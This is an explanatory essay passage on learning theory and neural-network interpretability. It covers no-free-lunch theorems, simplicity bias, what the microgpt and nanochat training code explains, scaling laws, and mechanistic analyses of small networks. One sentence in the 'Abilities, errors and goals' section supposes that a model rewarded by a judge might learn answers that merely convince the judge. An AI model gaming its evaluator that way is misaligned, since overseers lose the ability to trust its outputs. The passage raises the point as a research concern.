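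Legg's short predictor isn't a practical learner either, because it could need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make a prediction after only 100 bits. It has to be slow because otherwise we could print its contrary sequence within the 2ⁿ limit, and it would have to learn a sequence on which it is always wrong.

If a predictor is fast, the sequence that contradicts its every prediction is also fast to compute, but something has to keep running the predictor to generate it. An opponent with a copy of the program could do this, though the weather presumably does not.

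Legg's last theorem applies to any consistent system of axioms that can express the claim that a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Once n passes some limit, we can't use the system to prove this claim about any predictor. If we could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. The program would need only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write. For large enough n, it would be shorter than any program that prints such a predictor can be, which is a contradiction.

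Legg estimates that m would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and machine, though he doesn't give a calculation. Many ordinary programs are longer than 1,000 bits, so the limit applies at realistic sizes. But the theorem concerns only this one extremely strong claim about a predictor, and we can still prove weaker guarantees. Legg himself proves, for example, that a short predictor learns every sequence within the 2ⁿ limit. His abstract therefore goes too far when it describes the theorem as a limit on the mathematical analysis of intelligent systems in general.

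### No-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out general learners. David Wolpert's 1996 version is about programs that learn to label things from examples. If we average over every possible way of labelling those things, every learner has the same accuracy on unseen examples, which is 50 per cent when there are two labels.

Suppose four pictures are each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner sees that the first three are labelled 1. Of the 16 possible labellings, only 1111 and 1110 fit. A learner that guesses 1 for the last picture is right in the first case, and one that guesses 0 is right in the second. If the two labellings are equally likely, neither learner has an advantage.

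Averaging over all labellings amounts to assuming that someone chose each label by tossing a coin, and nobody should expect to learn anything from coin tosses. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, give a version that makes this explicit. They measure how many bits per label it takes to record the correct labels with the help of a classifier p's predictions. For n random labels of C kinds, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

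bits per label ≥ log₂ C − [K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c]/n.

Guessing among C possible labels takes log₂ C bits per label. A classifier can reduce this by at most about its complexity in bits divided by the number of examples. With two labels and a billion examples, a classifier with a complexity of a million bits can save only about a thousandth of a bit per label.

Labels in real data can be much more compressible than random labels. Goldblum and colleagues trained image networks and added up the bits needed to encode the compressed network, the code and the network's remaining errors. The totals were far smaller than the number of bits needed to list the labels directly, so the labels were almost certainly not random. They also arranged tables of data, including data on airline delays and clicks, as images. Networks designed for pictures could still learn from them, even though neighbouring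 pixels had no special relationship.

These experiments are good evidence that one design can work in several unrelated fields. Goldblum and colleagues' explanation is that real data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity and neural networks tend to favour simple answers. But low complexity can't be the whole explanation, because a sequence built to contradict every prediction of a short predictor also has low complexity. A practical learner has to assume something more specific, perhaps that the data come from processes that take little computation, or that they contain the kinds of patterns its architecture picks up easily.

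### Simplicity bias in neural networks

A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions it uses to go beyond its examples. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes one such bias, a tendency of neural networks to prefer simple functions even before training. Sterkenburg discusses an experiment in which Mingard and colleagues chose the weights of a small network at random and recorded which function it computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function f was roughly 2^(−K̃(f)), where K̃(f) estimates the complexity of f by how much Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method, can shorten a description of it.

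This looks a lot like Solomonoff's formula, and Mingard and colleagues suggest exploring the connection. Sterkenburg is sceptical because any computable predictor favours short descriptions in some language, so the resemblance doesn't show that networks approximate an ideal learner. He thinks it is more useful to ask which kinds of data suit this bias. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly objects that calling the bias "Occam's razor" makes a specific assumption about the data sound like a general principle of good reasoning.

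Researchers are still working out which kind of simplicity neural networks are biased towards. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that looking for networks with small weights, as engineers often do, already strongly favours functions with short programs. But it acknowledges that Solomonoff's theory depends on a choice of language, and that for any finite set of data, someone could choose a language that makes the data look simple.

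A preference for simple functions can also lead a network to learn the wrong thing. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the rule with the lowest total cost, which is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to record the data with its help. For example, suppose a network is learning to recognise cows, and most of the cows in its pictures are standing on grass. A rule that looks for grass might take 100 bits to describe and leave a cost of 0.5 bits per picture. A rule that looks for the shape of a cow might take 10,000 bits but leave only 0.1 bits per picture. The two totals are equal when

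100 + 0.5n = 10,000 + 0.1n,

which gives n = 24,750 pictures. With fewer pictures the grass rule is cheaper, and the network will fail to recognise a cow on a beach. In tests on partly artificial data, Marty and colleagues found that networks changed from simple features to complex ones in the order that this theory predicts. The same training program can therefore produce a grass detector or a cow detector, depending on how many pictures it receives.

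## Does the code that trains a network explain the trained network?

The training program for a neural network is usually short, and engineers can explain every line of it. They can also use it to predict some things about the finished network, such as its average error. But the same program may produce a cow detector or a grass detector, depending on the pictures used for training. To know which one it will produce, we also need the data, and for a language model the data usually take up far more bits than the weights.

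### Lillicrap and Kording's argument

Lillicrap and Kording point out that a short program can produce a network whose weights nobody can interpret. They conclude that, for now, we understand such networks best through their architecture, objective and learning rule, which students can learn from a few screens of code. They suggest that neuroscientists should likewise ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

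Lillicrap and Kording give two reasons why a trained network may have no short explanation, the first of which comes from games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has 10¹⁶⁰⁰ plausible games, assuming 100 options at each of 800 moves, and nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for it, despite many instruction books. They think that however many rules a Go player has learned, the remaining ones would still help a lot.

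The number of games is weak evidence, though. In Nim, where players take turns removing objects from heaps, a short rule gives a winning move from any winnable position, however large the heaps are. A short program could also play Go perfectly by following every possible continuation to the end and choosing the move with the best guaranteed result, but no computer could finish running it. Go seems to lack a perfect strategy that is both short and fast.

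The second reason is that the world is full of facts that don't follow from anything simpler. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. People can recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object, and Lillicrap and Kording think people may know megabytes about each. At one megabyte per category, that would be 30 gigabytes, or forty times the size of the genome. Most of the information in a working model must therefore come from the world.

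These reasons apply to different networks. AlphaZero learned Go without any human games, so its weights have a short description. They are hard to understand because getting from that description to the weights takes so much computation. An image recogniser contains facts that its designers never wrote down, such as what a balloon looks like, and nobody could work these out from its training code.

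Lillicrap and Kording also say that a real explanation of a trained network would let us write a powerful image recogniser or Go player directly, without training it. This is a good test of whether an explanation is complete, but an engineer who understands how the network stores and uses facts might still fail it because they lack the facts themselves, such as those about balloons. Someone else might pass by writing a network that plays Go in a completely different way from the trained one. Researchers have come closest to passing the test with very small networks, some of which use algorithms that people can write down.

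### A training program in 200 lines

Microgpt, the 200-line script, makes it easy to see what comes from the code and what comes from the data. As Karpathy explains in *microgpt*, the script downloads 32,033 first names and trains a network to produce similar ones. The network works with 27 symbols, which are the letters of the alphabet and a marker for the start or end of a name. Training repeats these steps:

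1. Replace the current letter with a list of 16 adjustable numbers, and add another 16 that depend on its position in the name.
2. Combine the result with information from earlier letters, using a part of the network called attention.
3. Pass this through two more layers and calculate a probability for each of the 27 symbols that could come next.
4. After doing this for a whole name, compare the probabilities with the symbols that actually came next.
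5. Adjust all 4,192 weights slightly to improve the predictions.

After training on 1,000 names, which takes about a minute on a laptop, the network can invent names such as "karia" and "vialan". Karpathy mentions some patterns that a network like this picks up, such as that names often start with a consonant and that "q" and "u" tend to appear together. Neither pattern is in the script. If we replaced the file of names with a file of cities, the network would learn to invent cities without any other change to the code. The code therefore can't explain why one network produces names and the other produces cities.

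### Counting the data

If we run the same training program on the same data with the same random numbers, we should get the same weights. This gives an upper limit on their complexity:

K(weights) ≤ code + data + random seed + c.

All terms are in bits. The seed is a number from which the computer generates all its random choices. Karpathy sets it to 42 in microgpt, so it takes almost no space. The constant c depends on the programming language.

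On large systems, chips that work in parallel may round their results slightly differently each time. The README for nanochat, the larger of Karpathy's two projects, says that training on one chip instead of eight gives "~identical results". To reproduce the weights exactly, we would also have to record any rounding differences, so the limit needs another term for them.

The largest nanochat model in the README has 1.9 billion weights. Karpathy trained it on 38 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words averaging about 4.8 characters each.

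| Part | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Code (333,989 characters) | 2.7 million bits |
| Weights, at 16 bits each | 30 billion bits |
| Training text, compressed | 137 billion bits |
| Training text, at 8 bits per character | 1,460 billion bits |

The compressed figure is a rough estimate. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely words need fewer bits. According to the *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard*, a smaller nanochat model from January 2026 needed about 0.75 bits per byte of text, where one byte is roughly one character.

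The code is about 11,000 times shorter than the weights. But the code and training text together are several times longer than the weights, even with the text compressed. Listing the weights would be a shorter description, so the limit above isn't useful for this model.

The same is true of larger models trained in the same proportions. Nanochat's README recommends 20 tokens per weight, or about 72 bits of compressed text for each 16-bit weight. At these rates, the compressed data are longer than the weights if a model trains on more than about 4.4 tokens per weight.

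For someone who already has the training text, the recipe is a compact description of the weights. The conditional complexity, K(weights | data), is at most a few million bits. But nobody has memorized the text, and reading its 38 billion tokens at 250 words a minute would take more than 200 years without a break.

### Prequential coding

Much of the training text leaves little trace in the weights. For example, a network may learn the format of phone numbers without memorising most of the ones it sees. Prequential coding estimates how much the network learned.

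Suppose a sender wants to transmit the training text to a receiver. Both have the training program and the same untrained network, but only the sender has the text. If the network gives the next symbol probability p, the sender can transmit that symbol in about log₂(1/p) bits. Both then train their networks on it and move on to the next one. By the end, the receiver has the whole text and an identical trained network, although the sender never transmitted any weights.

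The total cost is the sum of the network's prediction losses during training, as long as it sees each piece of text only once. Some of that cost is for details that even the finished network can't predict. To leave those out, we subtract what the same text would cost with the finished network:

learned bits ≈ Σ [log₂(1/pᵢ) − log₂(1/p_final,ᵢ)],

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gave to symbol i when it first saw it, and p_final,ᵢ is the probability that the finished network gives it.

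Microgpt uses each of its 1,000 training names once, so we can estimate how much it learned from them. Its loss starts at about 4.8 bits per symbol, equivalent to guessing evenly among 27 options, and ends at about 3.4. If names average seven symbols, including the end marker, and the loss falls in a straight line, sending the names would take about 28,600 bits using the network as it trains, compared with 23,900 using the finished network. The difference, about 4,700 bits, is what the network learned. The true figure is probably lower, because losses usually fall fastest at the beginning.

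Listing the 4,192 weights would take about 67,000 bits at 16 bits each, or 268,000 at the precision Python uses. The names take only 28,600 bits, so most of the digits in the weights have little to do with names. Many of them just reflect the random starting values. For microgpt, the recipe also describes the exact weights in fewer bits than a list does, since the 48,000 bits of code and the names total 76,600 bits, compared with 268,000 for the list.

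To estimate how much nanochat's network learned, we would need the full record of its losses. If they averaged 0.05 bits per byte above the final loss, the network would have learned about 9 billion bits, which is less than a third of the length of its weights but still far too much for anyone to read.

The estimate depends on the training method as well as on what the network learns. A badly chosen learning rate can make a network learn slowly, which raises the estimate even if the network ends up making the same predictions. The estimate is also only an amount, so we can't learn from it that microgpt learned, among other things, to expect a "u" after a "q".

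### Nielsen's thousand-line forecast

Nielsen predicted in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* that nobody would ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that could match or exceed human thinking. He also didn't expect to find a very easily described neural network that could do it. But he thought researchers should act as though such a program existed, because optimists try more things and so discover more.

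Microgpt has only a fifth as many lines as Nielsen's limit allows. Karpathy claims that the changes needed for a commercial model don't alter the core algorithm, though his list of them is long.

| | Microgpt | Commercial language models |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 32,033 names | trillions of tokens, filtered and carefully mixed |
| Vocabulary | 27 symbols | about 100,000 tokens |
| Weights | 4,192 | hundreds of billions |
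| One training step | one name | millions of tokens |
| Training | a minute on a laptop | months on thousands of chips |
| Post-training | none | example conversations, then rewards for good answers |

Everything outside the script, which Karpathy describes as "just efficiency", makes a great difference to training time. Training time grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. By that measure, the 1.9-billion-weight nanochat model needed about 2.5 trillion times as much work as microgpt. Microgpt's code would take nearly five million years to do that work on the same laptop, even if the laptop had enough memory. Nanochat took 33 hours on eight specialised chips.

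Nanochat's 8,304 lines are well over Nielsen's limit, and its models are still weak. Willison reports that about $100 of computing can train one that can hold a conversation. In the README's sample results, a model trained on that budget scored 32 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25 per cent, and 8 per cent on a set of school maths problems. According to the README, the larger model outperforms GPT-2 but falls far short of GPT-5.

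Neither program comes close to what Nielsen had in mind, so neither refutes his forecast. But he didn't say whether the data count towards the thousand lines. His forecast was always likely to hold if they do. If they don't, and Karpathy is right about the core algorithm, a short program might train something like a commercial model, given the right data and an enormous amount of time.

Post-training makes this less certain. Its first stage only replaces the training documents with example conversations, which doesn't require a new algorithm. In the second stage, the model's answers are scored by a program, a group of people or another large model, and the last two can't be written in a thousand lines of code.

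Some short lines of code take a lot of work to find. A learning rate is a single number, but Karpathy says a wrong setting can waste millions of dollars in a large training run, so teams first run many smaller experiments. Nielsen is probably right about complete systems, including everything their developers supply, but he may well be wrong about the learning algorithm alone if we count today's best models as intelligent in his sense.

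### Two objections

In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) reply to Lillicrap and Kording that understanding a network's code is not the same as understanding the network. They imagine a model with 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code. We would still understand the code better than the weights, so code can't be easier to understand just because it is shorter. They think we understand code because we can trace the effects of each part. If a programmer makes a mistake in ordinary code, we can work out what will go wrong, but we often can't work out what a bad choice of architecture will do.

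Their example shows that code can be easier to understand than something shorter. It doesn't show that length is unimportant, because a team of programmers can still manage 10,000 lines. The point about tracing effects is stronger, because we can explain what each line of microgpt does during a training step without knowing what 1,000 steps will produce.

Ierusalem and Senin propose prediction as the test of understanding. If you tell me that the best model for a task has 100 layers, I should be able to reply that 101 would be better. This may be too strict, since the difference could be smaller than the effect of changing the random seed. But it is reasonable to ask anyone who claims to understand a network's design to pass a weaker test, which is to predict the effect of doubling the network's size.

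The second objection is that the design includes the data, which are not compact. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, asks whether an account of vision will always have to include all of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs used to train image recognisers. She hopes a much shorter set of statistics could replace the photographs. Image generators already condense many features of natural pictures, but they are also large networks that someone would have to explain.

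Lindsay also sees signs that trained networks have shorter descriptions than their full lists of weights. In one study, researchers could predict up to 95 per cent of a network's weights from the other 5 per cent. If this worked for the larger nanochat model, we would still have 95 million weights to explain.

### What we can predict from the design

The best-known predictions are scaling laws, which relate a network's average loss to its size and the amount of training data. A common form is

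L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers train a range of smaller networks and choose the constants E, A, B, α and β that fit the results. They can then estimate the loss of a larger network before training it. If α is 0.3, for example, a network with ten times as many weights has half as large a second term. E is the loss that remains however large the network and its dataset become.

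Developers can also use a scaling law to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computing between network size and data. If α and β are equal, the best way to use 100 times as much computing is to make both the network and the dataset ten times larger. This keeps the ratio of tokens to weights constant, as in nanochat's rule of 20 tokens per weight.

Scaling laws pass the weaker version of Ierusalem and Senin's test, at least for average loss. However, researchers can't derive the constants in these laws from the training code and have to measure them. The constants may change with the data or the architecture.

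For some simplified networks, theorists can calculate the whole course of training. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020), in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, describe work on deep linear networks, which have several layers but only multiply and add. The simplest example has two weights in a row, u and v, so it multiplies its input by a = uv. Suppose the correct multiplier is s, and both weights start at the same small value. If training reduces the squared error in very small steps, then

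da/dt = 2a(s − a).

At first, a grows slowly because it is tiny, then it rises quickly and levels off near s. If a starts at 0.001, it reaches half its final value at time 1.04 when s is 4, and at time 3.45 when s is 1. By the time a network has half learned the stronger pattern, it has learned less than 1 per cent of the weaker one. A single-layer network follows da/dt = s − a instead, so it learns both patterns at the same relative pace, although it ends up with the same answers as the deeper network.

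In larger linear networks, s measures how strongly a pattern appears in the data. Animals and plants differ in many properties, while roses and daisies differ in only a few. A deep network therefore learns in distinct stages, separating animals from plants before it separates roses from daisies. Children learn these categories in the same order.

This also answers Lindsay's question for one simple kind of network. When a linear network learns by reducing squared error, the data affect training only through the correlations among the inputs and between inputs and outputs. A table of these correlations can replace a dataset of any length. Networks that recognise photographs depend on much more complicated patterns, and nobody has found an equally short summary of those patterns.

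Comparing designs can explain some of what develops inside more realistic networks. Image recognisers usually develop edge detectors in their first layer, whereas in animals, the cells nearest the eye respond to small light or dark spots. Lindsay describes an experiment that restricted a network's early connections to imitate the narrow optic nerve. The network then developed spot detectors in its early layers and edge detectors in later ones. This suggests that the optic nerve may partly explain why animals have spot detectors, and the researchers learned this without interpreting every weight.

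In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that results like scaling laws and the solutions for linear networks are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They point out that we know the equations of training and can record every weight at every step, but training is still hard to understand because so many parts interact. They hope to predict overall quantities, as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

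So far this is mainly a research programme. Simon and colleagues, who work on such theories, acknowledge that engineers still find most training methods by trial and error and make little use of theory. They list predicting scaling laws from first principles as an open problem.

Lillicrap and Kording had warned that the comparison with a gas could be misleading for brains, because gas molecules are interchangeable and neurons may not be. They argued that no compact model of the brain could perform tasks that depend on a complicated world. Simon and colleagues don't need a model that can perform such tasks, because a theory can correctly predict how often a network will misidentify balloons without containing any information about what balloons look like.

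### Abilities, errors and goals

A network's particular abilities are hard to infer from a prediction of its average loss. Suppose only one token in a million depends on a certain skill, and the network's loss on those tokens falls from 10 bits to zero. Its average loss then falls by just 0.00001 bits per token, which is too small to notice in a scaling law. Yet users or safety researchers might care a great deal about that skill.

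Researchers have usually discovered a network's characteristic errors by testing it after training. Lindsay reports that image recognisers often rely too much on texture and too little on shape. Saxe and colleagues describe networks that confused dogs with guitars, a mistake that neither people nor monkeys tended to make. The training code rewards correct labels and contains no instruction to prefer texture. Once researchers knew about the problem, they could reduce it by training on pictures with altered textures. Knowing the design helped them correct the error, even though it hadn't led them to expect it.

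We also can't predict from the objective in the code what goal a network will learn. Shuvaev and colleagues' simulated cheetahs, for example, learned very different ways of moving from the same reward. Developers may reward a language model for answers that a judge rates highly. The model could learn to give correct answers, or answers that merely convince the judge. If both earn the same reward during training, we can't tell from the reward which the model has learned.

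## Do small trained networks contain algorithms short enough to write down?

Training code may not tell us what a network has learned, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out which algorithms it carries out. Their clearest successes are with small networks, but size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. One network with about 227,000 weights adds numbers by a method that can be written on a single line, while nobody has fully explained another network with only 432 weights.

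### Modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Clocks use p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition with p = 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible input pairs for training.

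A programmer can do this task in one line of code, so the behaviour has a short description. What nobody knew was how the network did it. Nanda and colleagues found that it turns the numbers into angles. With p = 7, for example, the method adds 5 and 4 as follows:

1. Divide a full circle into seven equal parts of 51.4° each, so that 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. Store the cosine and sine of each angle.
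2. Find the cosine and sine of the two angles added together, using rules such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Here the cosine is 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, which belongs to an angle of 102.9°.
3. Compare this angle with the angle of every possible answer. The cosine of the difference is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.
4. Repeat the process with all the angles multiplied by some whole number k, and add up the scores.

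| Possible answer | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer wins by 0.38 with one value of k and by 1.60 with two. When p is 113, the extra values matter much more, because with any single k two wrong answers score 0.998. The network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its score for an answer c is roughly

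score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where a and b are the inputs and each αₖ is a constant.

Regular patterns in the weights suggested this formula, which explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs. Nanda and colleagues then tested it by changing the network and measuring its loss, which was originally 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

| Change | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with simple trigonometric formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
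| Replace the outputs with the formula above | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove all but the five values of k from the outputs | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten signals from the middle layer that carry the five cosines and five sines | 5.27, worse than guessing |

The formula performs slightly better than the network it describes, so the part of the network's outputs that it omits was mostly harmful noise. The formula doesn't describe the exact weights, which also contain that noise.

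The network soon got every training example right, but it kept failing on new pairs for thousands of passes through the data. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the trigonometric method, although its accuracy on new pairs barely changed. It then lost the memorised answers, and that accuracy jumped. Weight decay, a setting that pushes weights towards zero, seems to drive this process, since the trigonometric solution needs smaller weights than memorising does.

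*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as still the most complete demonstration that researchers can track an algorithm as it forms. The review adds that they usually have to analyse the finished network before they can do this. Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would come, and their analysis took a lot of manual work.

### A second algorithm for the same task

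Networks trained on modular addition do not always learn this method, although for a few months it looked as though they would. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that fairly small changes to a network could lead it to a different one. The paper used p = 59 and called the original method the Clock. In one of its networks, attention could not vary with the input, which made it harder to multiply cosines and sines. This network averaged the two points on the circle instead.

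For example, on a clock face, the points halfway between 11 and 1 and halfway between 10 and 2 both lie in the direction of 12. The point halfway between 5 and 7 lies in the direction of 6. All three pairs add up to 12, and their midpoints are on the vertical line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices, so Zhong and colleagues named this method the Pizza.

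The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. For example, 3 + 9 and 1 + 7 have different answers, but the midpoint of each pair is at the centre. The network avoids this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and with three it was 91.4 per cent.

The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in this network's outputs, but the Clock formula also explained 75 per cent. So a formula for the wrong algorithm can fit a network's outputs quite well, particularly when both algorithms give the right answer. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm at once, and others that didn't arrange the numbers in a circle.

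They had confirmed what one layer of the network computes by trying every possible input, but had not explained how the layer does it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) tries to explain this by treating the layer as a way of approximating an integral.

The two methods may also be more similar than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and only the right answer is in every set.

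Whether these networks share an algorithm therefore depends on how much detail we include. We could treat the Clock and the Pizza as two ways of carrying out the same step, just as different programs can carry out Euclid's method. But we still need to distinguish them if we want to know which inputs a network will get wrong.

### Compact proofs

We can prove that a network is right at least 95 per cent of the time by running it on every input. If we understand how the network works, we may be able to prove this with far less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to score explanations of networks. An explanation scores well if it leads to a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the network's true accuracy.

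Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. By my count, each has 8,320 weights in its matrices. The networks all work in much the same way: they give any number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy the number that gets the most attention.

There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Because attention produces a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could prove that a network handles a list correctly if it handles certain simpler lists made from the same numbers. For the list 5, 60, 12, 33, the simpler lists contain only 60, 33 and at most one of 5 and 12. This leaves far fewer cases to check. Shorter proofs group cases together and assume the worst case for each part of the network separately.

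| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Assume the worst about each part | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for linked parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first reduction shortens the proof by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. The next shortens it by a factor of only 16 and loses another 25 points.

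The correction in the last two rows deals with worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10 when some number is small and 0 when it is large, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but if we take the worst case for each part separately, we can only guarantee a total of at least 0. In the table, accounting for how the parts are linked doubles the guarantee without making the proof noticeably longer.

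Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally needed more understanding of the network. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees when the explanation more closely matched what the network did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, wherever it came from.

The results also show how much a one-sentence explanation can leave out. The short proofs built on "Attend to the largest number and copy it" still left roughly 4,000 to 8,000 numbers to read off from the network, which has only about 8,000 weights. Copying caused much of the difficulty. Gross and colleagues could see that the network copied numbers but not how its weights did it, so they had to multiply out the matrices and check.

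Another problem was that small errors weakened the proofs. The table that determines attention follows a simple pattern almost exactly, but it is the product of several matrices that each follow their pattern less exactly. The errors mostly cancel in practice, but a proof that simplifies each matrix has to allow for them all adding up, so it guarantees almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. If so, a network could follow a simple algorithm and still have no short proof that it works, though we might get further by accepting a well-founded estimate instead of a guarantee.

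### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI safety, looks for estimates of this kind. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Handmade version | ARC's assessment |
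|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% | fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | more or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with a larger network | not fully understood |

These networks read one number at a time and keep a few values in memory, replacing any negative value with zero. After reading x and then y, the handmade version of the smallest network holds y − x and x − y in memory, with the negative one set to zero. It subtracts the second value from the first to score position one, and does the reverse for position two. For 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so it correctly picks the first position. The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its two coefficients don't match perfectly, so it makes one mistake in about 13,000 lists.

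ARC wants explanations that let it deduce a network's accuracy from the weights, without running the network on examples, and at least as closely as random testing would with the same amount of computing. This standard is demanding because random testing is already precise. For the 432-weight network, 10,000 random lists would typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

Full understanding is harder still. ARC measures in bits the coincidences that an explanation must take for granted, and compares the total with the number of bits that training needed to select the weights. For the 10-weight network, the signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, four further comparisons for 4, and two close matches between coefficients for about 22. The total is about 40 bits, which is plausibly no more than training needed. Checking cases one by one works for this network,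 but the number of cases can grow exponentially with list length.

In the 432-weight network, ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out. This is a sensible way to find the second largest number. For example, in the list 3, 9, 5, leaving out the 3 or the 5 gives a maximum of 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 5. Most of the other 11 neurons have many connections with one another, and ARC could not match them to a clear role.

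Readers have since tried to interpret the network in a LessWrong discussion, *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*. One found a formula that closely fits the activity of four neurons. Another noticed that the network makes no mistakes if every number except the largest two is set to zero, and that it represents its answer differently depending on which of the two comes first. This reader's later account uses 90 matrices, one for each pair of positions. None of this work provides the estimate ARC asked for, and at the end of August *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still presented the networks as uninterpreted.

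Even a network of only 432 numbers can be hard to explain. At 32 bits each, the numbers take up nearly 14,000 bits, about 250 times as many as the table of a six-state Turing machine, and no one has yet been able to explain some of those tables. An exact description of the network must also account for the 4.7 per cent of lists that it gets wrong, which the short program for finding the second-largest number doesn't do because it is always right.

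Having few weights may make a network harder to explain. ARC's handmade solution needs 22 neurons to work cleanly, but the trained network has only 16, so it may have to use the same neurons for several purposes. The modular addition network has about 500 times as many weights, enough to keep its five frequencies mostly separate. We therefore shouldn't assume that a network with a billion weights is millions of times harder to explain than the 16-neuron one, or that it is any easier. ARC thinks researchers will probably need to find networks of a few hundred weights easy to understand before they can fully understand large language models.

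### Would the methods find a compact design?

When researchers fail to find a short algorithm, there may be none, or their methods may have missed it. One way to test the methods is to apply them to a system we already understand. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. The methods revealed patterns in its activity but not how it processes information, even though engineers know the chip's design completely.

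Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, counts this among the reasons to worry about such methods, but thinks trained networks are a better test because they are more like brains. Work on these networks has already exposed one weakness in the methods. Neuroscientists have long paid special attention to cells that respond strongly to one kind of stimulus, but in artificial networks this selectivity matters much less for performance than they had assumed, and is sometimes associated with worse performance.

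Researchers can also write a program, compile it into a transformer's weights, and check whether a method recovers it. Lindsay's general warning about known answers applies here, because someone who knows the answer may steer towards it without noticing, and tidy examples favour methods that find the tidy algorithms we already expect. Lindsay would rather use a method to form a hypothesis about a trained network and then test that hypothesis by experiment, as Nanda and colleagues did when they removed frequencies from their network.

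Stephen Casper avoided part of the problem by keeping the answer secret. He trained two networks to label inputs according to hidden rules and challenged others to find the rules and explain the networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first, an image network. For the second, a transformer, *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* reports that they understood how it assigns labels but could not recover Casper's rule. They argued that the network had never learned it. Casper accepted this as a qualified solution, according to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*.

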